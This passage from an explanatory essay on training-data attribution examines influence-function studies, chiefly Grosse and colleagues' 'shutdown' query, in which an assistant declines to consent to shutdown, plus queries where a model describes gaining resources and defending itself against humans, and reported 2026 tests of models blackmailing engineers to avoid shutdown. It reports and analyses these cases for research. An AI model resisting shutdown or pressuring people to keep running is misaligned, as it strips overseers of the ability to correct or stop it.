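The paper calls these slopes α, a letter also used for the two kinds of exponent. The differences between reasoning and factual questions are small, and only the one for correct answers from the 35B model is significant at the 5 percent level. Noise may contribute too. The steepest slope, −0.45, is for a question whose top document is an unrelated page about a 1946 lunar eclipse.

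These tails are much lighter than the three that Grosse and colleagues singled out, though they resemble the other five. At a slope of −0.36, the top document scores only about 9 times as much as the 500th, compared with about 130 times when a is 1.28. The top ten account for about 8 percent of the top 500's total score, instead of 42 percent. Fitting a line to a log-log plot is a crude way to estimate an exponent, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

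Ruis and colleagues give only one share as an example, with the top 5 percent of positive documents holding 20 percent of the positive mass. An exponential distribution would give the same figure. The distribution therefore need not be heavy-tailed at that depth, and most of the mass could lie in many unremarkable documents.

### From a partial scan to the whole corpus

Both studies scored only a fraction of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used their fitted curves to decide how much to score. They had already scored 10,000 candidates chosen for word overlap with each query, and they wanted an unfiltered scan to contain ten sequences as influential as the best of those.

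The calculation starts from the lowest score in the fitted tail, x_min, which one sequence in 10,000 exceeds. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a higher target s is 0.0001 × (x_min/s)^a. To expect ten such sequences, a scan must therefore cover

N = 100,000 × (s/x_min)^a

sequences. If the target is ten times x_min, this gives 1.9 million for a = 1.28, 3.7 million for a = 1.57 and 63 million for a = 2.8. For most queries, their own targets and exponents led to an estimate of about 5 million, so they scanned at least 10 million in their later experiments. The criterion guarantees only that the scan will do as well as the word-overlap filter. It does not ensure that the scan finds the most influential sequences in the corpus.

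*OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that the fully public training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A scan of 5 million 512-token sequences would cover about one in 1,800 of those tokens.

The number of sequences above a given score can be estimated for the whole corpus without fitting a curve. If the scan is a random sample and contains ten sequences above 0.1, a corpus 1,800 times larger should contain about 18,000. The top score is much harder to predict. In the corpus, it would typically be about 15 times higher than in the scan if a is 2.8, and about 350 times higher if a is 1.28. If the top score in the scan were 0.1, the top score in the corpus would therefore be about 1.5 or 35, depending on a. A score of 35 exceeds the entire information content of many short answers, so the heavier power law must fail at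 some score above those in the scan, and the scan cannot show where.

Ruis and colleagues point out that reasoning might depend on documents so rare that a random sample misses them, which would reverse their main finding. They think this unlikely because the top documents look relevant, the correlations are strong, and the control questions do not show the same pattern. It would also be odd for a model to learn simple subtraction and multiplication from rare documents. These reasons are good but indirect, and only a fuller scan would settle the question.

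Computing time is the main obstacle to measuring influence across a whole corpus. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) reports that scoring 100,000 shortened documents for a single query on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model takes about 16 hours on one GPU. At that rate, one query over all 3.2 billion documents would take about 58 years. Batching would spread that time across several queries. *OLMoTrace* searches the entire corpus, but it looks for matching text, which takes much less compute than estimating influence.

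### Later work on open models

Outsiders can repeat these measurements on open models with public training data. No one appears to have published a comparable distribution for the pretraining data of OLMo or of Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters. Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly reduced the compute needed for attribution or tested the quality of the highest-ranked examples.

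*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) came closest in scale. It scored up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for 1,000 queries on each of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. This produces billions of scores, enough to draw a full distribution for every query, but the paper's main results cover storage, speed and the top-ranked examples. An AI judge rated the relevance of each query's top-ranked example from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 3.04 for OLMo and 2.91 for Apertus.

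*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) plots a distribution of influence scores for OLMo models, but it includes only the mean and standard deviation of the ten retrieved examples for each test question. The plot shows how these top lists differ between questions but doesn't cover lower-ranked sequences.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, report that influence is concentrated in a small fraction of examples, but their method depends on this being true. It measures how a model responds to about 1,000 overlapping subsets of the training data, then estimates individual scores for as many as 11.4 million examples. Many different sets of scores fit so few measurements equally well, so the method applies a penalty that favours solutions in which most scores are zero. The calculation that justifies this approach assumes about 50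 influential examples per query. The penalty would produce a short list even if influence were diffuse, so the estimated scores are not independent evidence of concentration, however well they predict the effects of removing subsets.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. They then took one further training step on the top-ranked samples and measured how much the probability of a generated passage changed. For Wikipedia, the change was 134 percent with the top sample alone and 77 percent with the top 20 together. For the literary texts, it grew from 98 percent with one sample to 471 percent with 20. Berdoz and colleagues take this growth as a sign that style typically draws on several training passages rather than one. The measure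 does not distinguish increases from decreases and stops at 20 samples, so the results suggest a difference in how widely influence is spread but do not give its distribution.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies influence over the course of training, which has also been neglected. It estimates the influence of individual examples across the saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. These estimates describe an example's overall contribution to training, so they cannot show how many sequences influenced a particular answer.

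### Fine-tuning, model size and missing parameters

Even a complete scan of the pretraining data would miss part of what produced an assistant's answer, because developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on further examples. Neither large study scored those examples. Grosse and colleagues say their results concern how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, before fine-tuning made some responses more likely than others. Ruis and colleagues took completions and query gradients from fine-tuned models, but computed the document gradients and curvature on the base models.

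*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) traces the influence of pretraining data through fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model. The data for both stages had been public, but parts of the pretraining corpus were withdrawn over copyright before the study, so the researchers used a copy without them.

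Many developers never release their corpora. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instead searches an open corpus that probably resembles the private one. Such a search can identify the kind of text that may have shaped a model, but it cannot establish that the model saw a given document.

Substituting one model for another is risky, because a ranking made with one may be almost useless for identifying which documents influenced the other. Grosse and colleagues studied answers from an assistant larger than any model they computed influence scores for, and were unsure how far their conclusions carried over. Ruis and colleagues later compared two models trained on the same data, using 36 shared questions. The average correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores was 0.02, and the highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both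 models answered in identical words.

Finally, both studies left the attention parameters out of their influence calculations. These parameters control how a model combines information from different positions in a text, and earlier research has linked them to some forms of reasoning. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the specific numbers in a reasoning question hardly affected its influence scores, and suggested that the attention layers may process those numbers. If so, the low scores for reasoning would partly reflect the missing parameters, and some documents from which the model learned to reason could rank far too low.

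## A published case: explaining a refusal to be shut down from its top examples

Grosse and colleagues opened their 2023 study with a query they called "shutdown". A user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to a shutdown. The assistant declines in 58 words, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

In his talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said he did not think this model could prevent a shutdown. But what a model writes affects its later reasoning, so an expressed wish to survive could eventually lead to action. The assistant might have expressed this wish because it was imitating stories in which machines want to live, or because it had worked out that a system can't achieve its goals once it is off. Grosse and colleagues favoured imitation, largely because of the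 lists of top training examples.

### The three passages on display

The opening figure shows three passages for the 52-billion-parameter model. One is a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal asks why the crew must leave while a crew member keeps his hand near a cutoff switch. Another follows a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The last is a comic dialogue among the parts of a chronically ill body. According to the study, their common theme is a desire to go on "staying/living/operating" when faced with an ending.

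Several choices determined which passages readers saw:

- The team scored only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so the Hal and desert passages are the top two of a partial scan.
- The ill-body dialogue came from the separate set that the team had filtered by word overlap. The figure labels it correctly, but the introduction calls it simply the third sequence. It is not among the ten highest-ranked sequences from the unfiltered scan.
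- The team applied its filter for spurious sequences. They divided the root of the summed squares of the token influences by the sum of their absolute values, and set the threshold at 2/3. When k tokens share the influence equally, the ratio is 1/√k, so the rule catches sequences in which one or two tokens out of 512 carry nearly everything.
- They cropped the passages and shaded the tokens by influence.

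Grosse and colleagues disclosed all of this. They also printed the ten highest-ranked sequences for both the smallest and the largest model at greater length in an appendix, so readers can compare the displayed passages with the rest of the list.

### The full list of ten

These are the ten sequences for the largest model, in the order printed.

| Rank | Passage | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal and the departing crew | Machine |
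| 2 | A man dying of thirst in a desert | Survival |
| 3 | A triangle, a square and a circle discuss beings who live on a line | Neither |
| 4 | A commentator attacks a US intelligence estimate about jihadism | Neither |
| 5 | A file of stock replies for a chatbot | Machine |
| 6 | Aliens consider whether humanity may go on living | Survival |
| 7 | A household AI freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good | Machine |
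| 8 | A car dealer fails to collect payment for a truck | Neither |
| 9 | Internet users question a machine that has come from space | Machine |
| 10 | A writer argues that the law cannot force anyone to donate bone marrow or carry a pregnancy | Neither |

Four of the ten concern neither machines nor survival, but the list is still related to the query's topic. Even if 1% of the passages in the corpus concerned AI or robots, a random ten would include four or more such passages only about twice in a million draws.

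It is less clear what the link means, because none of the four machine passages shows an AI refusing a shutdown. Grosse said in the talk that Hal is not trying to prevent a shutdown in this scene, only expressing humanlike feelings such as loneliness. In the chatbot file, the bot denies that it can feel fear, hate or worry, which is nearly the opposite of what the assistant said. But training on text in which a machine talks about its own feelings might make the assistant's reply more likely, whether the machine says it has those feelings or denies it.

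The study describes the influential sequences as "largely" science fiction in which an AI behaves in a humanlike or lifelike way. Three of the ten printed sequences fit that description, or four if the chatbot file counts as fiction. The team may have been describing a longer list.

Shared wording could also explain some of the entries. The assistant says its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment, and the passage on jihadism contains "dependence on the continuation of". The assistant's reply also shares "continue existing" with the alien passage and "do not consent" with the bone-marrow passage. For the 810-million-parameter model, phrases like these account for the whole list, which includes a history of the Episcopal Church and a report on arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that attribution from a single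 test example can favour similar syntax over similar meaning.

Grosse's team tested how much the wording could explain by translating the query into Korean and Turkish and scoring the same ten English sequences against the translations. The influence almost vanished with the smallest model, but with the largest, Grosse said, it was as strong as for the English query. The largest model therefore responds to something beyond English phrases, although the translations still mention existence, continuation and consent.

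A different selection from the same ten could have suggested a different explanation. Passages 4, 8 and 10 involve legal disputes over war crimes, an unpaid bill and control of one's own body. Someone who saw only those three could reasonably conclude that the assistant had learned to refuse from people asserting their legal rights. There are 120 ways to choose three passages from ten. Two of the three that Grosse and colleagues chose were the top two, so they did not search the combinations for the ones that best fit an explanation. But their three fit the survival theme much better than the full ten do.

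### The scores in proportion

Grosse and colleagues printed scores for two related queries, but not for the shutdown passages. In "paperclips", a user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and invites the assistant to think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. The plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In "superintelligent", a user asks about the assistant's goals, and it says it wants to become superintelligent, gain resources and defend itself against humans.

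| Query | Model | Displayed passage | Score | Rise in the completion's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips | 810 million | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | 0.910 | 148% |
| paperclips | 52 billion | An article on machines becoming self-aware | 0.075 | 8% |
| superintelligent | 810 million | A page about Minecraft servers | 0.229 | 26% |
| superintelligent | 52 billion | An article on machines that disable their off switches | 0.088 | 9% |

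The passages that look most like explanations have the lowest scores. If a tenth of the large model's answers to the paperclips question were ruthless plans of this kind, and the self-awareness article affected only the choice of plan and not the wording, one more copy of the article would raise that proportion from 10 percent to 10.8 percent. Doubling the completion's probability would take about nine more copies, if the estimate held for several copies at once.

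Few sequences scored as high as 0.1. Even if all ten printed shutdown passages did, adding one more copy of each to the training data would raise the reply's log-probability by only 1 nat in total. If the model gave each word an average probability of 37 percent, the 58-word reply would have a log-probability of about −58 nats.

These proportions matter because the study lists as a finding that examples or descriptions of similar behaviour "primarily" influence role-playing. To support that claim, the team would need to classify sequences far down the ranking and add up their scores.

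The displayed paperclips passage ranked fourth, and according to the caption, the team chose it "for illustration". It describes an AI that might hide its abilities until it could protect itself from humans, then switches to an unrelated text about climate change and gender. The appendix prints the top five. The first is an essay on a game in which the player turns the universe into paperclips. The second is an extract on the probability that we live in a simulation, and the third is an interview about abolishing suffering. The fifth explains the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI with a harmless-sounding goal uses up everything to achieve it.

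The main text says that the top sequences for these two queries were "almost entirely" articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Of the five sequences printed for the paperclips query, the simulation extract and the interview are not mainly about that, though they come from the same philosophical circles as the thought experiment. Grosse said in the talk that the top 20 all resembled posts on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, and that a large fraction discussed the paperclip scenario itself. For the superintelligent query, readers can see only one passage per model.

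### From a shared theme to a mechanism

Grosse and colleagues describe a range of possible explanations for role-playing. At one end, a model combines phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in psychological detail, or plans how to achieve that character's goals. In between, it has learned how certain kinds of agents tend to behave but not why.

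Their argument against copying is good. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, and their keyword search would probably have found any that existed, because it favours text that shares words with the query. The passages that ranked highly were related by theme, so the researchers concluded that the model imitates at an abstract level.

They then argued against planning. If the refusal or the paperclip plan had come from planning, they would have expected to find training sequences about complex plans, and they saw none. They called this "weak evidence" and acknowledged that a model could have learned to plan from a great many examples, so that "no individual sequence rises to the top". But they argued that the results strongly support the simpler hypothesis of imitation, so by Occam's razor there is no need to assume more sophisticated abilities.

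The reply does not answer the objection. Occam's razor is a reason to think imitation more plausible before looking at the evidence. That reason may still be right, but if both hypotheses predict the same top list, the scan makes imitation neither more nor less plausible.

The method could also fail to reveal planning. A general ability to plan would probably depend on internal mechanisms formed during training, and influence functions can miss the text that helped form them.

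The two hypotheses also overlap. The article displayed for the superintelligent query argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee will want to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off. A model could repeat the behaviour described there, or it could learn the argument and apply it to its own situation. Grosse and colleagues say that learning from explicit descriptions of how agents behave supports their hypothesis. But this article also contains the reasoning a planner would use, so its high rank fits either hypothesis.

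### A worked example with likelihoods

A likelihood ratio shows how much depends on the objection. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Here the observation is a top list full of texts about AI and survival, with none about complex plans. Suppose that imitation would produce such a list 90 percent of the time. If the model plans, let q be the probability that the source of this ability stays hidden, either because the influence is spread thin or because the method misses it. In that case the same list also appears 90 percent of the time. If the source is not hidden, texts about planning usually reach the top, and the observed kind of list appears only 10 percent of the time. The probability of the list under planning is then

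0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

| q | Probability of the list under planning | Likelihood ratio for imitation | Belief in imitation, starting from 50% | Belief in imitation, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 52% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 64% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 83% | 95% |

The list is useful evidence if planning would usually leave visible traces, but it barely changes the odds if planning would almost always stay hidden. The numbers are invented, but the result depends more on q than on anything in the list, and the study doesn't estimate q.

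Ruis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Relevant documents did reach the top of their rankings for arithmetic and algebra questions, so the sources of a skill are not always hidden. But a document can match an arithmetic question in little besides the procedure. The shutdown reply covers many subjects, such as existence, experiments and consent, and texts on any of them can also take up the ten places. That suggests a fairly high q for the shutdown query, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

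Adding copying as a third hypothesis explains how Grosse and colleagues could write both that the results strongly support imitation and that they are only weak evidence against planning. Suppose all three hypotheses start equally probable, copying would produce this list 5 percent of the time, and q is 0.9. After seeing the list, the probability of copying falls from 33 to 3 percent. Imitation rises to 51 percent, with almost all of the gain drawn from copying, and planning also rises, to 46 percent.

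### Observations that would tell imitation from planning

Grosse mentioned in passing during the talk that the word "paperclips" is "tainted", because asking the same question about staplers does not produce this kind of answer. This comparison helps distinguish imitation from planning without using influence scores. A model that had worked out what a superintelligent agent would do should resist shutdown just as strongly when the question is about staplers, but a model imitating articles about paperclips probably would not. If the stapler result has a probability of 80 percent under imitation and 10 percent under planning, the likelihood ratio is 8, higher than any in the table, and even odds become an 89 percent probability of imitation.

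It was only a remark in a talk, with no count of trials, and it was about paperclips rather than the shutdown query. The study also reports that this version of the assistant often ended its role-playing with a disclaimer that the behaviour was unrealistic or unethical, which also looks more like playing a part than planning.

Researchers could run a similar comparison for the refusal itself. They could give the assistant a task and vary whether a shutdown would prevent its completion, while keeping the tone and vocabulary of the conversation the same. A planner should resist more when the shutdown would prevent the task from being completed, while a model following familiar stories should respond more to cues such as a scientist asking a machine for permission to end its life.

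Influence scores could also help if researchers computed each training sequence's influence on the difference between the log-probabilities of a refusal and an otherwise similar consent. Sindlinger and colleagues made this kind of comparison with correct and incorrect sentences. Taking the difference would cancel much of the effect of shared subject matter and show which texts push the model towards refusing.

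They could also use the correlation test that Ruis and colleagues applied to reasoning questions. If one planning ability contributes to many answers, the scores for the shutdown refusal should correlate with the scores for answers about ordinary goals under threat, such as a shopkeeper resisting closure. If the model is imitating stories about AI, the correlation should be strongest among prompts about AI and weak elsewhere. Both patterns could appear, which would suggest that the refusal comes from both the planning ability and imitation.

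Researchers can also rewrite a training passage and see how its influence changes. Grosse and colleagues did this with an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Paraphrases kept their influence as long as the name came last, but when it came first, the sentence had no more influence than the name alone. Researchers could do the same with the Hal scene by making Hal a human, or by keeping the machine but removing the farewell, to see which change lowers the score. Each version needs only one new training gradient, whereas the original search needed millions.

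None of these tests on the scored model would fully explain the assistant's answer, because the assistant was a larger, fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning might have taught it to express preferences in the first person, for example. Grosse said in the talk that if a language model ever began scheming against people, the scheming would probably be an unintended consequence of fine-tuning, the stage he most wants to understand.

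### Stories about AI as an explanation since 2023

Retellings of the example left out some of its detail from the start. In its August 2023 summary for general readers, Anthropic described the large model's top sequences as "involving themes like survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs". The summary kept two important caveats, that influence is diffuse and that the work covers only pretrained models, but it did not mention the unrelated passages in the list or discuss planning.

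The broader idea that stories teach AI systems to resist shutdown came up again in May 2026, this time in connection with more serious behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry were placed in fictional dilemmas and sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. A news report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quotes Anthropic's view that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It also quotes the technical post's statement that the model "most likely learned" the unsafe behaviour "through science fiction stories".

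The 2026 claim is close to the conclusion Grosse and colleagues drew from their lists, but it is unclear whether those lists contributed to it. It also goes further by explaining what a fine-tuned assistant did in a test. The words "most likely" keep some of the earlier caution. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) drops that caution, reporting that the company "has traced its model's most uncomfortable behaviour to the corpus of science fiction".

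"Traced" suggests that someone linked the behaviour to particular texts. One experiment in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* supports a less specific claim, that the behaviour came from pretraining and later training failed to remove it. The company ran a scaled-down version of its post-training (the stages after pretraining), focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. But pretraining data includes news, forum arguments and research papers about AI risk as well as fiction, so the result does not single out fiction as the source.

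According to the same news report, Anthropic thinks the best remedy may be further training on synthetic stories in which an AI acts ethically. If this works, it will show that stories can change a model's behaviour, but not that they caused the original behaviour, because new training can override a behaviour whatever its source. Pretraining experiments can test that cause more directly by varying the amount and kind of text about AI.

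## Reader studies: how people connect an example to an output

Grosse and colleagues relied on their own reading of the top lists when they attributed the assistant's refusal to be shut down to imitation. They also hired crowdworkers through the data-labelling company Surge AI to read top-ranked sequences and describe how each one related to its query. The workers found a connection for most of the sequences. How much this finding shows depends on how often people would also connect a random passage to the same query. The study doesn't mention showing workers random passages, so it gives no estimate of that rate, but experiments on other kinds of top list do.

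### The crowdworkers' task

The study used seven of the team's most frequent queries: a physics puzzle about a bullet, a question about *The Lord of the Rings*, a sentence on inflation, the first US president, a word problem about a babysitter's pay, a piece of search code, and an offer to an AI assistant to trade harmlessness for helpfulness. For each query, workers read six of the most influential sequences for each of three models (52 billion, 6.4 billion and 810 million parameters), making 126 query-sequence pairs in total. They summarised each sequence, then explained in about one sentence how it related to the query.

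The researchers told the workers that the texts came from a chatbot's training data and that experiments suggested the texts "may have influenced" how the chatbot processed the query. They also warned that some connections "might be subtle" and asked workers to say if a text seemed completely irrelevant. Workers could therefore reject a text, but they had already been told that experiments pointed to an influence.

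Grosse and colleagues conclude that the workers found a majority of the sequences relevant, and the published answers support this. Workers denied any connection outright in only 15 of the 126 answers. In at least a dozen more, they named a connection but called it tenuous or said it was the only one they could find.

Workers rejected one of 42 pairs outright for the largest model and seven of 42 for each of the two smaller models. This comparison is better evidence than the overall majority, because workers had the same instructions for all three models, so any pressure to find a connection should have affected the three results equally. However, five of the smallest model's seven rejections came from one query. The tables also give only one answer per pair, so we cannot tell whether a second worker would have agreed.

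### Connections through a single word

Some of the stated connections are very weak.

| Query | Model | Training sequence | Score | Connection the worker gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet fired into the sky | 52 billion | How photographers use light | 0.045 | Photographers also take "shots" |
| The first US president | 52 billion | The end of David Tennant's time in *Doctor Who* | 0.014 | Both mention a "first" |
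| The trade offered to an AI assistant | 52 billion | A story about a slug that thinks it is a snail | 0.086 | Shadows in the story behave harmfully |
| How economists measure inflation | 6.4 billion | NASA reports, including some on lava | 0.118 | Lava flows inflate too |
| Search code | 6.4 billion | A Dutch article about a Kia electric car | 0.032 | Car names combine letters and numbers |
| A babysitter's pay | 810 million | Login code for a website | 5.510 | The code contains many dollar signs |

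A weak connection can still be the right explanation, because small models respond strongly to shared wording. The word "inflation" may be why the lava text scored highly. But the workers had no way to check this, and some claimed more than a resemblance. The worker who read the lava text wrote that the model "appears to be connecting" the two meanings of inflation. Another, reading an article that names George Washington as the first president, concluded that "the model just had to use that information for the answer". But the article's score was 0.011, so one more copy would make the answer only about 1 percent more likely.

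The *Doctor Who* text ranked above that article and first of the six, at 0.014, while the two texts that directly call Washington the first president ranked fifth and sixth. For the bullet query, the photography text had the same published score as a discussion of a bullet's muzzle velocity. The highest score in any of the tables, 9.924, went to a text about German politics that the worker called irrelevant to the babysitting problem. Taken literally, this score means one extra copy would make the answer about 20,000 times more likely. The tables include sequences, marked in grey, that the team's filter flagged as spurious, so the workers may have read some passages that a filtered list would have dropped.

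Long passages make chance connections easy to find. Suppose a query and its answer contain 20 distinctive words, and each word appears, independently of the others, in 5 percent of passages. A random passage would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one of them. Several workers answered by listing shared words like these. One connected the bullet puzzle to a page with travel distances and grave listings through the words "distance", "straight line", "directions" and "fly".

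The workers named or guessed at a connection for 111 of the 126 pairs, or 88 percent. If they would do the same for 30 percent of random passages, they would be about three times as likely to state a connection for a top-ranked passage as for a random one. If they would do so for 80 percent, they would be only 1.1 times as likely, and the majority would provide almost no evidence.

### How often people see a pattern in random sentences

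*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) included the kind of control that the crowdworker study lacked. BERT is a language model that converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each called a neuron. Researchers often try to work out what a neuron represents by reading the sentences for which it is highest. Lists of these sentences resemble lists of the most influential training passages, but they rank sentences by their effect on a neuron rather than by their contribution to training.

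The team made sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Two annotators looked in each set for a pattern that covered at least three sentences. They knew which collection of text the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-ranked or random.

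| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found patterns far more often in the top-ranked sets than in the random ones, so the top-ranked sentences did have something in common. But a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. That is the more relevant false-alarm rate for a study that reports one answer per pair, as the crowdworker study does. Annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

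The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, shared a pattern as often as those for single neurons did. This result is more damaging because there is little reason to expect an arbitrary mixture to represent a single idea. The patterns also changed with the text searched. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

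Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences. The highest-scoring sentences in any direction often come from the same group, so they share a subject even if the direction has no clear meaning. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so a search of another collection finds a different group. Some sentences were outliers that scored highly for many neurons. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1 percent of sentences filled 48 percent of the top places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

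Similar problems could affect influence lists. Ten top passages may share a theme because they resemble one another, and readers might find a different theme in passages from another part of the corpus. Passages with unusually large gradients can also rank highly for many queries, much like the outliers in the Quora collection. Random passages alone are therefore not a sufficient control, and researchers should also show readers the top list for an unrelated query, which serves the same purpose as a random direction.

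The percentages from the BERT study do not apply directly to the influence study. The BERT annotators looked for something that several short sentences had in common, while the crowdworkers compared one long passage with one query. The query narrows what counts as relevant, but a 512-token passage has many more possible matches, and the workers needed only one. The crowdworkers also knew that the researchers suspected a connection, whereas the annotators did not know which sets were random. The rate of false connections in the influence study could be well above a third, but only an experiment with influence lists can measure it.

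### Spotting the item that does not belong

Asking people to explain a connection encourages them to invent one. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) avoided this by asking people to find an item that did not belong. They studied topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of documents into topics. Researchers usually present a topic as a short list of its most probable words and judge by eye whether the list makes sense.

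In the main task, workers saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words in a topic, and the sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but common in another, so that workers couldn't spot it simply because it was rare. The intruder should be easy to find if the other five words belong together. Otherwise, workers have to guess and will be right about one time in six. Eight workers did each task, for three kinds of topic model and two collections of articles.

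In one of the lists that failed badly, the topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Someone asked to explain the same list might have suggested that the committee was regulating taxis.

In a second task, workers saw an article's title and opening sentences with four topics, three that the model had assigned to the article and one that it had not. This is closer to judging an influence list, because the worker compares each topic with a particular text. On both tasks, the type of model that was usually best at predicting unseen articles agreed least with people. Chang and colleagues conclude that standard measures of a model's accuracy do not show whether its topics make sense to people.

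Researchers could use the same design for influence lists by showing readers a query with three top-ranked passages and one random passage, then asking which passage had the least influence. Readers who guessed would be right a quarter of the time, and being good at inventing connections would not help them.

But a wrong answer would mean something different for an influence list. A topic is supposed to be a group of related words, so "taxis" is a fault in the topic. An influential passage might look irrelevant because it taught the model a grammatical pattern or a way of laying out an answer, and readers would reject it even if its score were correct. Chang and colleagues also told workers to focus on what words mean and ignore their grammar and spelling. That instruction would be a mistake for influence lists, because a passage's influence can come from its wording and layout.

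### An AI judge and a thousand sampled queries

The crowdworkers read lists only for queries that the researchers had chosen. If an attribution method produces a convincing list for 30 percent of queries, a researcher who tries 25 queries would find about seven or eight good lists, enough to fill a paper and make the method seem to work nearly always. This can happen even if the researcher doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because interesting lists attract more attention.

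Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation of LoRIF by sampling 1,000 queries each for OLMo and Apertus. They took prompts from a separate fine-tuning dataset, generated each model's responses and retrieved the top-ranked example for each response from the model's own fine-tuning data. The AI judge, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, did not see the influence scores.

Relevance ratings from the judge averaged close to 3 out of 5, which means "same broad topic". The judge rated 17.8 percent of the top examples for OLMo and 16.0 percent of those for Apertus completely irrelevant, and 19.2 and 15.1 percent nearly identical to the query. Nobody could estimate these proportions from hand-picked queries. For LoGRA, an earlier method that also uses influence functions, the judge rated 31.7 percent of the top examples for OLMo and 41.3 percent of those for Apertus completely irrelevant.

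Sampling the queries means researchers no longer pick them, but they still choose the population to sample from, the settings of each method and how much of each text the judge sees, in this case up to 2,000 characters. The evaluation also covers only the top example, and the paper describes no random decoys, so the judge's ratings have no baseline. If 40 percent of the queries and 40 percent of the training examples were mathematical, both texts would be mathematical in 16 percent of random pairs, and some of those pairs might receive a 3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge may also have systematic preferences.

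They also acknowledge that the ratings measure relevance rather than causal influence, and they ran another test that shows the difference. For this test, called tail-patch, they trained OLMo for one more step on the retrieved examples and measured how much the probability of the original response rose. They compared LoRIF and LoGRA with RepSim, which retrieves examples whose representations in the model resemble the query's.

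| Method | Rise in probability after the extra step (tail-patch, percent) | Average relevance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.986 | 3.04 |
| LoGRA | 0.546 | 2.49 |
| RepSim | 0.144 | 2.83 |

The judge rated RepSim's examples more relevant than LoGRA's, but training on LoGRA's raised the probability of the response nearly four times as much. Someone who chose between the two methods by reading their top examples would have picked the one with less effect on the model. However, the test favours LoGRA and LoRIF, because both look for examples whose gradients align with the query's, and an extra training step follows those gradients. Like an influence score, the test describes the finished model rather than the original training.

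In a safety case study, Li and colleagues again hand-picked examples, looking for ones that LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked first for many queries but RepSim did not retrieve. In one of these examples, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue, presented as fiction set in the future. The assistant considers the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then complies. This example ranked first for queries on other sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

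That is a plausible explanation, but a search for examples that rank first for many queries would also find any with unusual gradients, whatever the model learned from them. Li and colleagues propose replacing such responses with safer ones and testing the model again. This would be better evidence for the explanation than the resemblance between the texts.

### A blind test with decoys

None of these experiments asked readers to tell influential passages from random ones. Researchers could run this test with little more than the scores they already have.

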